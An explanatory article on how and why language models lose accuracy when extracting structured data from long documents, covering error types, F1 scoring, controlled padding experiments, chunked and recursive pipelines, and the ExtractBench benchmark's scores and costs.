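# Why language models lose accuracy on complex documents, and how the gap is measured

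## The task, the kinds of error and the basic scores

Document processing means extracting, classifying, merging or summarizing information from documents into a form specified in advance. Until recently people did nearly all of it, reading filings, insurance claims and government forms and typing the relevant values into a database. Ordinary database software was little help because the information sits in unstructured data, which Kang (2025), in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data*, defines as data where the information of interest is not natively present. In one of Kang's examples, a judge's opinion relies on some style of legal reasoning, but no label in the file records which one, so somebody has to read the opinion and decide. Large language models, programs that learn from vast collections of text to predict the next words, can now do a good part of this reading. They also make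 mistakes, and Kang worries that these are silent, with nothing in the output to show that an answer is wrong.

### From a police file to a table

Since 2018 California has required police agencies to release records of misconduct and use of force to anyone who asks. The news site CalMatters (2025) and three other newsrooms published a database of these records, which holds about 1.5 million pages from 12,000 cases and nearly 700 agencies. Language models did much of the sorting under continuous manual supervision, extracting dates and incident types and helping to group loose documents into cases, according to *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that worked on the database.

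A single case file can run to several hundred pages of police reports, court transcripts, internal affairs findings and medical examiners' reports. Suppose a journalist wants a list of every officer in one such file and each officer's acts of misconduct. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) opens with a version of this task and presents a system for building and improving this kind of processing. Two of the researchers worked on the police database.

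A scanned file is a set of page images. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the images into text, and it can misread a smudged or handwritten date before the language model receives anything. Some newer models accept the page images directly.

The model handles text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at roughly 75 English words. At 300 words a page, a 400-page file would come to 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. The context window is the most text a model can work with in one request, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of a million tokens for the company's current models, with up to 128,000 tokens of output and up to 600 PDF pages per request. The whole police file now fits, but Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of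 tokens grows.

Along with the file goes a prompt, the written instruction. Shankar and colleagues use one of a few lines: extract any misconduct or procedural violations, and give the officer's name and a brief description for each. They attach a schema, the list of fields the output must contain, with their types and often a description of each. Here it is a list of records with two text fields, the officer's name and the act. The answer usually comes back as JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values so that another program can load them. One entry might look like this:

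`{"officer_name": "J. Smith", "misconduct_instance": "Struck a handcuffed man"}`

An operator is a step in which a model processes documents by following a written instruction. Map runs the same prompt on each document separately and adds the resulting fields to that document. Filter applies a yes-or-no question to each document and keeps those for which the answer is yes. Reduce groups documents that share a value, such as an officer's name, and combines each group into one output. A pipeline is a sequence of operators. For the whole police collection, a filter could drop files unrelated to officers' conduct, a map could list the incidents in each remaining file, and a reduce could write one summary per officer. For the journalist's single file, the simplest pipeline is one map, in which a single model call takes the whole file and returns the list.

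### How the list can be wrong

A person who checks the list against the file may find several kinds of error. The list may leave out an incident that appears only in a witness statement on page 212, which is an omission. It may include a Taser discharge that the file nowhere describes, which is a hallucination. If the schema also has a date field, the output may give 4 February as 2 April, which is a wrong value. The list may also describe a real baton strike accurately but put it under the officer who reported it. This is a right value in the wrong place, and it is probably the hardest of these errors to catch, because a search of the file for either the name or the act will find it. Duplicates can appear when a pipeline covers several documents. Shankar and colleagues describe one person who appears as "Officer Smith" in one record and "J. Smith" in another, so the reduce step writes two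 incomplete summaries for one officer.

How often each kind of error occurs depends heavily on the task. Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard (2026), in *Demystifying Funding*, had a model extract up to six facts, such as the maximum award and the duration, from each of 101 British research funding announcements. They sorted all 60 errors that their best configuration made across 489 questions. Thirty were hallucinations, and in 26 of those the model had invented the figure entirely. Seventeen were right values for the wrong field, such as the total size of the fund instead of the largest single award. Nine were mismatched values, mostly rounding of money and small disagreements over duration. Four were omissions. That mix makes sense for a handful of direct questions about short documents (under 3,000 words on average), where there is little to overlook and a blank field to fill. Omission is the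 larger worry when the model must extract a list of unknown length, like the journalist's.

Studies define "hallucination" differently. Thorne and colleagues use the word only for invented values and count field mix-ups separately. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test set from the company Contextual AI, counts a hallucination whenever the output has a value and the correct answer is a blank. Under that rule, the same outputs in the funding study would have 47 hallucinations instead of 30. Readers therefore need to know each study's rule before comparing hallucination rates.

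Other fields have their own types of error. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) lists seven, including wrong units and wrong pairings, where the model swaps the measurements of two materials in the same paper.

### Why a valid output proves little

None of these errors breaks the format. Model providers now offer modes that force the output to fit a schema, and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* promises that no required field will be missing, but this guarantees only the shape of the answer. An empty list would fit the schema for the journalist's request even if the file described ten incidents. OpenAI cautions that such outputs "can still contain mistakes" and that a model may hallucinate when trying to fit a schema to an unrelated input. In the tests behind *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extraction from documents, some small models returned the correct JSON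 structure with most of the fields blank.

Ferguson and colleagues measured both validity and correctness for six models from late 2025 on 35 PDFs. On tables of sports results, 27 of 30 outputs were valid JSON, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which grades lists as well as single values, so a mistake in nesting the athletes' records can fail a list whose individual values are mostly right. Across all the documents, about 73% of the fields in valid outputs were correct. This figure better represents the accuracy of valid outputs, but it slightly overstates the models' accuracy because the valid outputs tended to be the easier ones.

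### Precision, recall and F1

Finding these errors requires an answer key, the set of correct answers that the output is scored against (many papers call it ground truth). For the police database, researchers read a sample of the original documents and annotated the dates, case types and other details by hand.

Say the key for the journalist's file has ten incidents. The model returns eight, and six of those are correct. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct:

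precision = 6 / 8 = 0.75

Recall is the share of correct items that the model returned:

recall = 6 / 10 = 0.60

F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The ordinary average would be 0.675, which is close to the F1 score. The harmonic mean matters when one of the two scores is very low. A model that returned only one incident, and got it right, would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. Its ordinary average would be 0.55, which looks acceptable, while its F1 would be 0.18.

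An omission lowers recall, while a hallucination or a duplicate lowers precision. An incident listed under the wrong officer lowers both, because the returned entry is wrong and the correct entry is missing.

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) tests a system that turns clinical dictation into structured fields. Over 199 cases, the system returned 2,236 correct items and 608 incorrect ones, and it missed 485. Its precision was therefore 0.79, its recall 0.82 and its F1 0.80. Of the 608 incorrect items, 498 were about something absent from that case's answer key. In the other 110, the system found the right item but gave it the wrong value.

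F1 gives equal weight to the two kinds of failure, but users often consider one worse. If the journalist's scores were swapped, to a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, F1 would stay at 0.67, but the list would have fewer omissions and more false accusations. For the police database, the team put precision ahead of recall because it particularly wanted to avoid incorrect outputs, as Tarak Shah, a data scientist on the project, explains in HRDAG's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025).

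A score also depends on what counts as one item. Suppose the journalist's two wrong entries describe real incidents but name the wrong officer. If each incident is one item, F1 is 0.67. If each value is one item, with a name and an act for each incident, 14 of the 16 returned values are correct and the key has 20, so F1 is 0.78. This second score, called value F1, is computed after matching the returned records to those in the key.

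Scores also depend on what counts as a match. Ferguson and colleagues set a rule for each field: identifiers must be identical, amounts may differ slightly, and a model judge (a language model that grades output) decides whether "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same company. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), standardizes dates and spacing and then, with few exceptions, requires exact equality. The same output could score noticeably lower under this stricter rule.

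### Three gaps

People who speak of an accuracy gap in document processing may have any of three quantities in mind.

The simplest measure of the gap is the distance from a perfect score. The journalist's list, with an F1 of 0.67, falls 0.33 short. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the best system scores 95.6%, which is 4.4 points short. LlamaIndex, their employer, makes that system. This measure is only as accurate as the answer key. If the annotators missed an incident that the model found, the model loses points for a correct answer.

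The gap can also mean the drop in accuracy from short to long documents. In the same benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash falls from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those of more than fifty. Length may not account for all 60 points, because long documents also tend to contain more items to extract. In the clinical test, the number of errors correlated more strongly with the number of items in the answer key (0.45) than with the length of the transcript (0.24). Separating the two effects requires experiments that vary length and keep everything else constant.

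The remaining sense of "gap" is the difference in accuracy between one model call and a better pipeline on the same documents. Shankar and colleagues report gains of 21 to 80%. These are relative improvements, not percentage points: a rise in F1 from 0.67 to 0.80 is 13 points, or about 20%. Their pipelines ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and a stronger model that gets more right in a single call has less room to improve. A better pipeline can also raise accuracy without reducing the drop on longer documents. If it adds ten points on both short and long documents, the difference between them stays the same.

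## Controlled tests of what document length alone does

To separate the effect of length from that of having more to extract, researchers take a question that a model can answer from a short text, add unrelated text around the evidence, and ask again. The question, evidence and correct answer stay the same, so if the answers get worse, the added text is the cause. With the journalist's police file, researchers would give the model a two-page witness statement and ask who used the baton, then repeat the question with the same statement somewhere inside 300 pages about a car theft.

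Making a document longer still changes several things at once. The model has more text to search, the evidence may be in a different place, and some of the added text may look like an answer. In later experiments, researchers try to separate these effects.

### The first padding experiments

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages that a search system could find without the answer in them. The researchers moved the answer passage from first to last and found that accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest at the two ends. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model of the time, answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the answer passage and 56.1% when given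 no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored below 56.1%, which was worse than relying on memory alone.

Even then, some models were better than others at finding information in the middle. In a simpler version of the test, models were given a random code and had to find its match in a list of up to 300 pairs. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, while several others missed pairs in the middle of the list.

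Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, controlled the padding more tightly. They wrote true-or-false problems that depend on two facts. For example, one part of a text states that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, another states that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the model must say whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. They padded 300 such problems from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000, or about eight pages. Average accuracy over five models fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the models lost more than half their advantage over guessing.

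Levy and colleagues also varied the padding. Accuracy fell even when the padding was only repeated copies of the two key paragraphs, which left nothing to search for and nothing irrelevant, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant text. Most models lost more accuracy with excerpts from unrelated books than with paragraphs from other problems of the same type, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

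### Eighteen models in 2025

By 2025 the usual test of how models handle long inputs was the "needle in a haystack", where a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. Leading models scored almost perfectly on the standard version, where the question and the hidden sentence share most of their words. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) made the test harder in controlled steps for 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. The three work at Chroma, a company in the retrieval business, which benefits from evidence that models handle long inputs badly because retrieval picks out the relevant passages and gives the model only those.

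One test asks for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. It uses eight needles, some worded much like the question and some only loosely related to it, and tries each at eight input lengths and 11 positions. On short inputs, the better models answered correctly even with the loosely related needles. As the inputs grew, accuracy fell faster with those needles than with the close matches. Since the models could make the connection in short inputs, the added text must account for the decline.

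Hong and colleagues then added distractors, sentences that almost answer the question, such as a tip from a professor when the question asks about a classmate's. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the loss grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to reply that the text held no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In an extraction task, the first kind of error would produce omissions and the second wrong values. Levy and colleagues found similar text less harmful than unrelated text, but they had removed every paragraph that mentioned a person or thing from the question, so their similar paragraphs could not be mistaken for the evidence. Many passages in a police file can be mistaken for it, since the file may describe four baton strikes by four officers.

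All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order, and nobody has a good explanation for this. The position of the needle made no notable difference, which doesn't match the U shape found in 2023. That U shape may have been specific to the models of that time, or it may appear only when the other passages compete with the right one, as they did in the Wikipedia test. The two experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

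A more natural test used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Each model answered every question twice, once from the full history (about 113,000 tokens) and once from only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better on the short version, including those that could reason at length before answering.

### Losing accuracy with the evidence in hand

In most of these tests, a model may fail because it never finds the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) checked for this by asking models to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, did so without error for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems padded to 30,000 tokens, about as often as for the unpadded ones. Padding still lowered its accuracy on the same problems by 24.2%.

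Du and colleagues then replaced the essays they had used as padding with blank spaces, and finally masked the padding so the model could not read it. The model then received the same input as in the short version, except that the evidence and the question were up to 30,000 empty positions apart. Llama's accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list of 50 fell from 97% to 47%. The accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small open model, fell from 66% to 32%.

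Larger commercial models held up much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o still got every sum right but lost 7 points on school math problems, while Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the math. The Claude results are best left out because they include identical rows for two different tasks, which is probably a copying error. The claim in the paper's title has strong support for two small models from 2024 and mixed support for larger ones.

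*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested newer reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. It put text from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad math problems. The models included Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
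|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models lost accuracy and reasoned 14 to 51% less. Putting two problems in one prompt hurt most of them more than adding Shakespeare did, and the same effect appears with the legal contracts. In a closer look at two of the models on 30 of the problems, the losses were mainly on the medium and hard ones. The models briefly dismissed the plays as irrelevant in their reasoning, but they stopped sooner after reaching a first answer.

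To test whether the padding itself caused the early stopping, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model rewrite the ending with different amounts of padding in front. The model ended its reasoning at that point 21% of the time with no padding and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of padding. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which usually begin a second check, also became much rarer with padding. This is good evidence that padding suppresses checking, but it is less certain that reduced checking explains the wrong answers. On hard science questions, Gemini 3 Flash cut its reasoning by 74% when an unrelated problem came earlier in the chat, but its score fell by only 0.9 points.

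### Why padding might hurt

The most common explanation is that longer documents dilute attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. Within one attention unit the weights add up to 1, so every added token competes for a share. If the evidence has 1,000 times the raw weight of one filler token, it receives half of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens and about 1% among 100,000. A real model has many such units and can learn to give filler almost no weight, so this dilution need not happen. The explanation remains a conjecture. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) presents it as established and cites the 2023 Wikipedia study, but that study varied the number and order of passages and did not measure attention. The masking test also counts against dilution as a full explanation, because masked padding takes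 no share of attention, yet the two small models still lost between 8 and 50 points at the longest setting, depending on the task.

Masking does not change the distance between tokens. A model encodes each token's position, and most of the text it trained on was probably much shorter than the inputs it now receives, so it has had little training in connecting a question with a fact 30,000 tokens away. Du and colleagues favor this explanation but did not test it by retraining a model. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports a retraining experiment on the lost-in-the-middle effect, in which Mistral 7B was trained on synthetic questions whose answers depended on passages of about 128 tokens placed within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The retrained model lost far less information from the middle. Training can therefore largely repair the position effect, at least in one small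 model, so training probably caused much of it.

The evidence is most direct for the harm from lookalike passages, because Hong and colleagues added them one at a time and the scores fell. They say they cannot explain the mechanism. A final possible explanation is that long inputs require many small judgments, all of which must be right. Testing this requires a different kind of task.

### Searching and counting

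In all the experiments above, the model needs a sentence or two from a long text. Stanford's *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) compared 11 models on tasks of several types, with 100 inputs of up to 128,000 tokens per task. GPT-4.1, the best model overall, scored 0.88 on questions whose answer is in one passage and 0.70 on questions that require combining passages. It scored 0.97 on multiple-choice questions about novels, though this may overstate its ability to use a long text. The testers renamed the characters, but the sample prompts are recognizably from *Jurassic Park* and *To the Lighthouse*, and a model that knows the book has less need to read it.

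GPT-4.1 scored only 0.214 on MRCR, a test in which the user makes the same request several times in a long chat and the model must reproduce one of the responses, such as the sixth riddle about cars. The best score of any model was 0.256. No step is difficult, but the model has to find all the riddles about cars and keep count. On summaries of whole novels, the best score was 0.176, but this is weak evidence that the summaries were bad. The metric, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording a summary shares, in order, with one reference summary, so a good summary in other words can score low. The five scores are not on the same scale. Only the fall from 0.88 to 0.70 is a clean comparison, because both tasks use the same metric.

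*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of tasks that require nearly the whole text. Its synthetic half strings together hundreds or thousands of short items, such as text messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The model must sort every item into a category that the input does not state, then answer a question about the totals, such as which category is most frequent or whether a category became more common after a certain date. People and models can sort the individual items almost without error. A numerical answer gets 0.75 of a point if it is off by one and 0.24 if it is off by five. Average scores, out of 100, fall steeply as the input gets longer.

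| Model | 8K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.3 | 64.3 | 53.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

Every added line is also one more thing to sort and count, so this is not a controlled test of length. It is closer to real extraction, though, and it allows a test of the many-judgments explanation. At roughly 50 tokens a line, 128,000 tokens hold about 2,500 lines. A model that sorts 99% of them correctly would get 25 wrong, and its exact count would be right only if the mistakes canceled out. If sorting errors were the main problem, giving the model the correct category for each line should fix most of it. Bertsch and colleagues did this for four models, and scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, with no consistently larger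 gain on longer inputs. The main weakness was therefore in picking out the relevant lines and adding them up, rather than in sorting them.

Models lose some points by not answering. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit while still reasoning on 45% of the synthetic questions and returned no answer. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and dismissed the rest as impossible or impractical, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83%. GPT-5.2 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 on the questions it attempted but scored far lower overall. It had also done very well on OpenAI's version of MRCR, so a high score on a search test does not guarantee a good result on counting. This matters when choosing a model because the major labs rely on MRCR. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a roundup on a personal website, describes a version with eight similar items as the standard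 long-context test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and warns that scores from different sources cannot be compared directly.

Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* is a more realistic test of the newest models. It uses a benchmark from the company Wisedocs, made up of long, fragmented medical records like those insurance reviewers work through. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7% each. The task is still hard, but these scores don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from length, because the records differ from the padding experiments in many other ways.

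### Reading in pieces

Du and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of input length by having the model copy out the relevant evidence and then answer in a fresh call that contained only the copy. On school math problems with about 26,000 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a separate test of answering questions from documents. The method depends on the copy being complete, which is safe to assume when the evidence is one paragraph but not when it is a list of unknown length.

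The MIT system in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) goes further by storing the document as a variable in a running Python session, outside the model's context window. The model receives only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. It then writes code to read parts of the text, search it or slice it. It can also write a loop that sends each slice to another model call with its own question and saves the answers in new variables. After each step, the model receives only a short extract of the code's output, so its own context stays small. The process ends when the model stores a final answer. For the journalist's file, the code might split the text into individual reports, use a model call to list the acts of misconduct in each, and join the lists.

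Zhang, Kraska and Khattab compared this method with plain calls to GPT-5, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls on slices. The tasks differ in how the work grows with the length of the text. Finding one hidden fact takes about the same amount of judgment however long the input is. In Oolong, the work grows in proportion to the number of lines. They added a harder version, Oolong-Pairs, in which the model must list pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the number of lines. An input of 32,000 tokens holds about 800 lines, which make about 320,000 pairs.

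Plain GPT-5 scored 44.0 on 50 Oolong questions at 131,000 tokens, but only 0.1 on Oolong-Pairs, where the inputs were a quarter as long. Oolong-Pairs also requires long lists as answers, which models tend to cut short, but the result still fits the view that length matters less than how much processing of the text a task requires. The recursive system scored 56.0 on Oolong and 58.0 on Oolong-Pairs. When the researchers let sub-calls make further sub-calls, up to three levels deep, the scores rose to 58.0 and 76.0. On questions about sets of 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens and are too long for GPT-5's context window, the system with one level of sub-calls scored 91.3.

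On the 1,000 documents and on Oolong, most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the text out of the context window rather than from recursion. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent (a model that works in repeated steps, opening files and running programs), scored 94.0 on the 1,000 documents once the researchers gave it the text as a file. It scored 52.0 on Oolong, about two questions out of 50 behind the recursive system. On Oolong-Pairs the sub-calls clearly matter, since OpenCode scored 4.8 and Claude Code, a similar agent from Anthropic, scored 6.5. A version of the recursive system that could write code but not call other models scored 36.0 on Oolong, lower than plain GPT-5. In runs with another model, that version had to sort lines using keyword rules, which are a poor substitute for reading each line.

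The gains also depend on the model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, improved from 36.0 to 48.0 on Oolong with one level of sub-calls but dropped to 26.0 with two, because it made frequent syntax errors and each extra level multiplied them. With GPT-5, an Oolong question cost an average of $0.43 instead of $0.14. Across the benchmarks, the typical run was cheaper than a plain call, but a few runs that had difficulty reaching an answer raised the average. For inputs below about 16,000 tokens, the recursive system had no consistent advantage.

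Documents also differ in how easily they can be split up. The Oolong questions in this comparison come from the synthetic half of the benchmark, where every line stands on its own and a program can cut the text between any two lines. Bertsch and colleagues built the other half from transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, in which players improvise for hours, return to earlier events and sometimes revise them. The answer key comes from fans' hand counts of dice rolls and spells. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it had to use a search tool and run code than when it read one or two transcripts whole. The agent was simple and could take only five steps, so a better one might do well. Still, an internal affairs file, where a finding on page 300 can overturn an allegation on page 12, is probably more like the transcripts than the list of headlines.

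## ExtractBench: long tables that come back incomplete

A bankruptcy filing that lists thousands of creditors is easier to split up than an internal affairs file, because each row can be read on its own. It is difficult because the answer is so long. In most of the padding experiments, the model returned a number or a sentence however long the text was, but a complete list of creditors is nearly as long as the filing. ExtractBench, which Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex published in July 2026, has many documents of this kind, including a 114-page creditor list with 86,242 values to return.

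The whole benchmark has 370 documents and 4,869 pages. It covers 67 document types, including fund holdings reports, invoices, customs forms and tax returns. All documents of a type share one schema, however different they look. Each document is tagged with its length, the condition of its pages (scanned, rotated, handwritten), the layout of its tables and what makes the task difficult. The difficulty may be a long list, a form crowded with labels and blanks, or a few facts buried in a lot of text, as in a 31-page government solicitation with six values to extract. The tags show where a system loses points, but some of the groups are small. While 252 documents have ten pages or fewer, only 20 have more than fifty, and three of those 20 are degraded copies of others in the set.

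### Building the answer key

Checking 86,242 values at five seconds each would take one person about 120 hours, so Zhang and colleagues used three methods, depending on the kind of document.

To build the answer key for real business documents, the researchers ran several extraction systems from different model families on the same schema. Any value that all of them returned went into the key. Where the systems disagreed, two coding agents separately checked the PDF to judge whether a system had misread it or the schema was ambiguous. A person settled the cases where the agents disagreed or were unsure. If the schema was at fault, the researchers rewrote the field's description and ran the systems again.

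For long lists, the researchers wrote the records first, copying or imitating a real filing, and a coding agent then wrote a program to lay them out as a PDF in the same style. The researchers therefore knew every value before the document existed, even for the largest one, a list of 26,725 pieces of unclaimed property.

The remaining method was human checking, used for 169 tax and oil-industry forms, some typed in the 1950s. Up to five systems voted on each field, an agent looked at the page to settle disagreements, and an annotator then accepted or corrected every value.

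Another 38 documents are copies from these groups, rotated slightly and made to look like faxes, photocopies or phone photos. They use the original keys.

### How value F1 works

The scorer first splits the output into cells. Each single field, such as an invoice number, is one cell, and so is each field of each record in a list. The scorer then standardizes dates and spacing. Almost any other difference counts as a mismatch, even the number 1000 versus the text "1,000".

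Next the scorer matches returned records to records in the key, because order does not count and rows may be missing. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, to find the one-to-one pairing with the fewest differing cells in total. Suppose a model returns two rows of five fields. Row 1 differs from key row A in one cell and from key row B in two. Row 2 differs from A in two cells and from B in all five. Matching the closest pair first would join row 1 to A and leave row 2 with B, for six mismatches in total. The Hungarian algorithm joins row 1 to B and row 2 to A, for four.

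The scorer then compares the paired cells. Missing records lower recall and extra records lower precision, but an error in a single field lowers both, even if the error is leaving the field blank when the document has a value. A field correctly left blank earns credit.

Take a table of 100 rows with five fields each, from which a model returns the first 40 rows without a mistake. The key has 500 cells and the output has 200, all correct:

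precision = 200 / 200 = 1.0

recall = 200 / 500 = 0.4

F1 = 2 × (1.0 × 0.4) / (1.0 + 0.4) = 0.57

A model that returned all 100 rows and got 215 of the 500 values wrong would also have an F1 of 0.57, but its precision and recall would both be 0.57. The gap between precision and recall therefore distinguishes a list that stops early from one that the model misread.

The benchmark's score is the unweighted average of its document scores, so a one-page form counts as much as the list of creditors. If a system returns nothing for a document, that document scores zero.

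### Scores and costs by length

Zhang and colleagues ran 14 systems in June and July 2026. Six were models that received the document and the schema in a single call, two were coding agents, and six were extraction APIs, commercial services that take a document and a schema and return structured data. LlamaIndex sells three of these APIs. The table gives average value F1 and cost in US cents per page for a selection of the systems.

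| System | Up to 10 pages | 11–50 pages | Over 50 pages | Cost, up to 10 pages | Cost, over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus (API) | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 8.3¢ | 7.5¢ |
| LlamaExtract Cost-Effective (API) | 90.8% | 80.1% | 69.2% | 1.0¢ | 1.0¢ |
| Reducto Deep Extract (API) | 94.2% | 80.5% | 92.0% | 38.0¢ | 50.6¢ |
| Extend Max Context (API) | 92.0% | 78.8% | 51.3% | 10.0¢ | 10.0¢ |
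| Codex with GPT-5.5 (agent) | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% | 35.8¢ | 4.3¢ |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (agent) | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 21.4¢ | 3.4¢ |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (single call) | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% | 1.2¢ | 0.24¢ |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (single call) | 77.4% | 76.4% | 35.8% | 0.25¢ | 0.05¢ |

The choice of system depends mostly on price for short documents, but every single-call model scored below 40% on the longest ones. There are only 20 long documents, so each counts for five points, and the 2.4-point gap between Agentic Plus and Reducto on them is about half a document.

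The paper describes coding agents as accurate but much more expensive, averaging 27.8 cents a page for Codex and 16.2 for Claude Code, against 8.1 for Agentic Plus. Those averages mostly reflect short documents, where an agent takes many steps to process a page or two. On documents over fifty pages, Claude Code costs less than half as much per page as Agentic Plus and scores six points lower, which many buyers would accept. LlamaIndex's launch post, *Introducing ExtractBench*, lists 27.8 cents for Codex at every length, which obscures how its cost per page changes on longer documents.

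The single-call results also depend on which models the company tried and the settings it used. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran on a low thinking setting, and GPT-5.4 Nano is the smallest in its family. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% in one call over all 370 documents, at 6.9 cents a page. The same model inside Codex scored 93.6%, so being able to open files and run programs added about five points. Claude models called directly scored around 30%, while Claude Code reached 87.1%. The most likely reason for the low scores is that Anthropic's service rejected many of the schemas. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for 43 documents, and its average on the other 327 works out to about 90%.

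### Running out of room to write

On the long documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 26.5%. Most of what it returned was right, but it left out most of the rows. Misreading would have lowered precision as well as recall.

A model can omit rows that it has read correctly, because there is a limit on how much it can write. The 114-page creditor list fits easily into a context window of a million tokens, but the full answer would take about 430,000 tokens, even at only five tokens per value. That is more than three times the 128,000 tokens that Anthropic's current models can write in one request.

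micro1's *LongExtractionBench* counts this cause separately from documents that are too long to read. The test has 225 documents, which average 358 pages and about 88,700 values, and Reducto commissioned it. Claude Opus 4.8 hit its output limit on 67 documents and could not take in another 41. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 66 and 15. GPT-5.5 never hit its output limit, but its answers were still incomplete: on the 198 documents it finished, it returned an average of 52.7% of the rows. So a model may also end its answer early, in valid form, with room to spare. That is arguably worse for the user than a cut-off answer, since a cut-off answer usually fails to load and somebody notices.

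In *LongArray-Extract*, Reyhan, Bajor and Hao (2026) found the same problem on 45 synthetic bank statements, clinical event listings and legal pleadings with up to 2,200 rows. Many systems did almost equally well below roughly 200 rows, but their scores differed more above that. GPT-5.5 returned an answer for all 45 documents but averaged 31.6%, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 83.1%. Some answers left out the end of the list, and others contained a sample of rows from the middle.

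Both remedies avoid asking the model for the whole list in one answer. Extend, the company where Reyhan and colleagues work, cuts a document into chunks according to the size and density of its tables, processes it in several passes, and repairs rows that fall across a cut. The coding agents in ExtractBench could instead write a program that copies the rows into a file, so the model never has to write them out. Their prompt recommended this for large regular tables. This probably helps explain why the agents' cost per page falls so steeply on long documents. Using a program works less well when the pages are poor or the layout is irregular, and Codex still missed about a fifth of the values on the longest documents.

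### Contextual AI's benchmark of the same name

Ferguson and colleagues had pointed to output size in February 2026 with their own ExtractBench. It is much smaller, with 35 documents and 12,867 values, and people wrote its answer key by hand in 67.9 hours. Seven company filings with the US securities regulator took 56 of those hours. The schema for these filings has 369 fields, and none of the six models produced valid output for any filing. The models that could open the credit agreements did best on them, even though the agreements average 137 pages, because their schema has only 13 fields. GPT-5 got 86.9% of those fields right.

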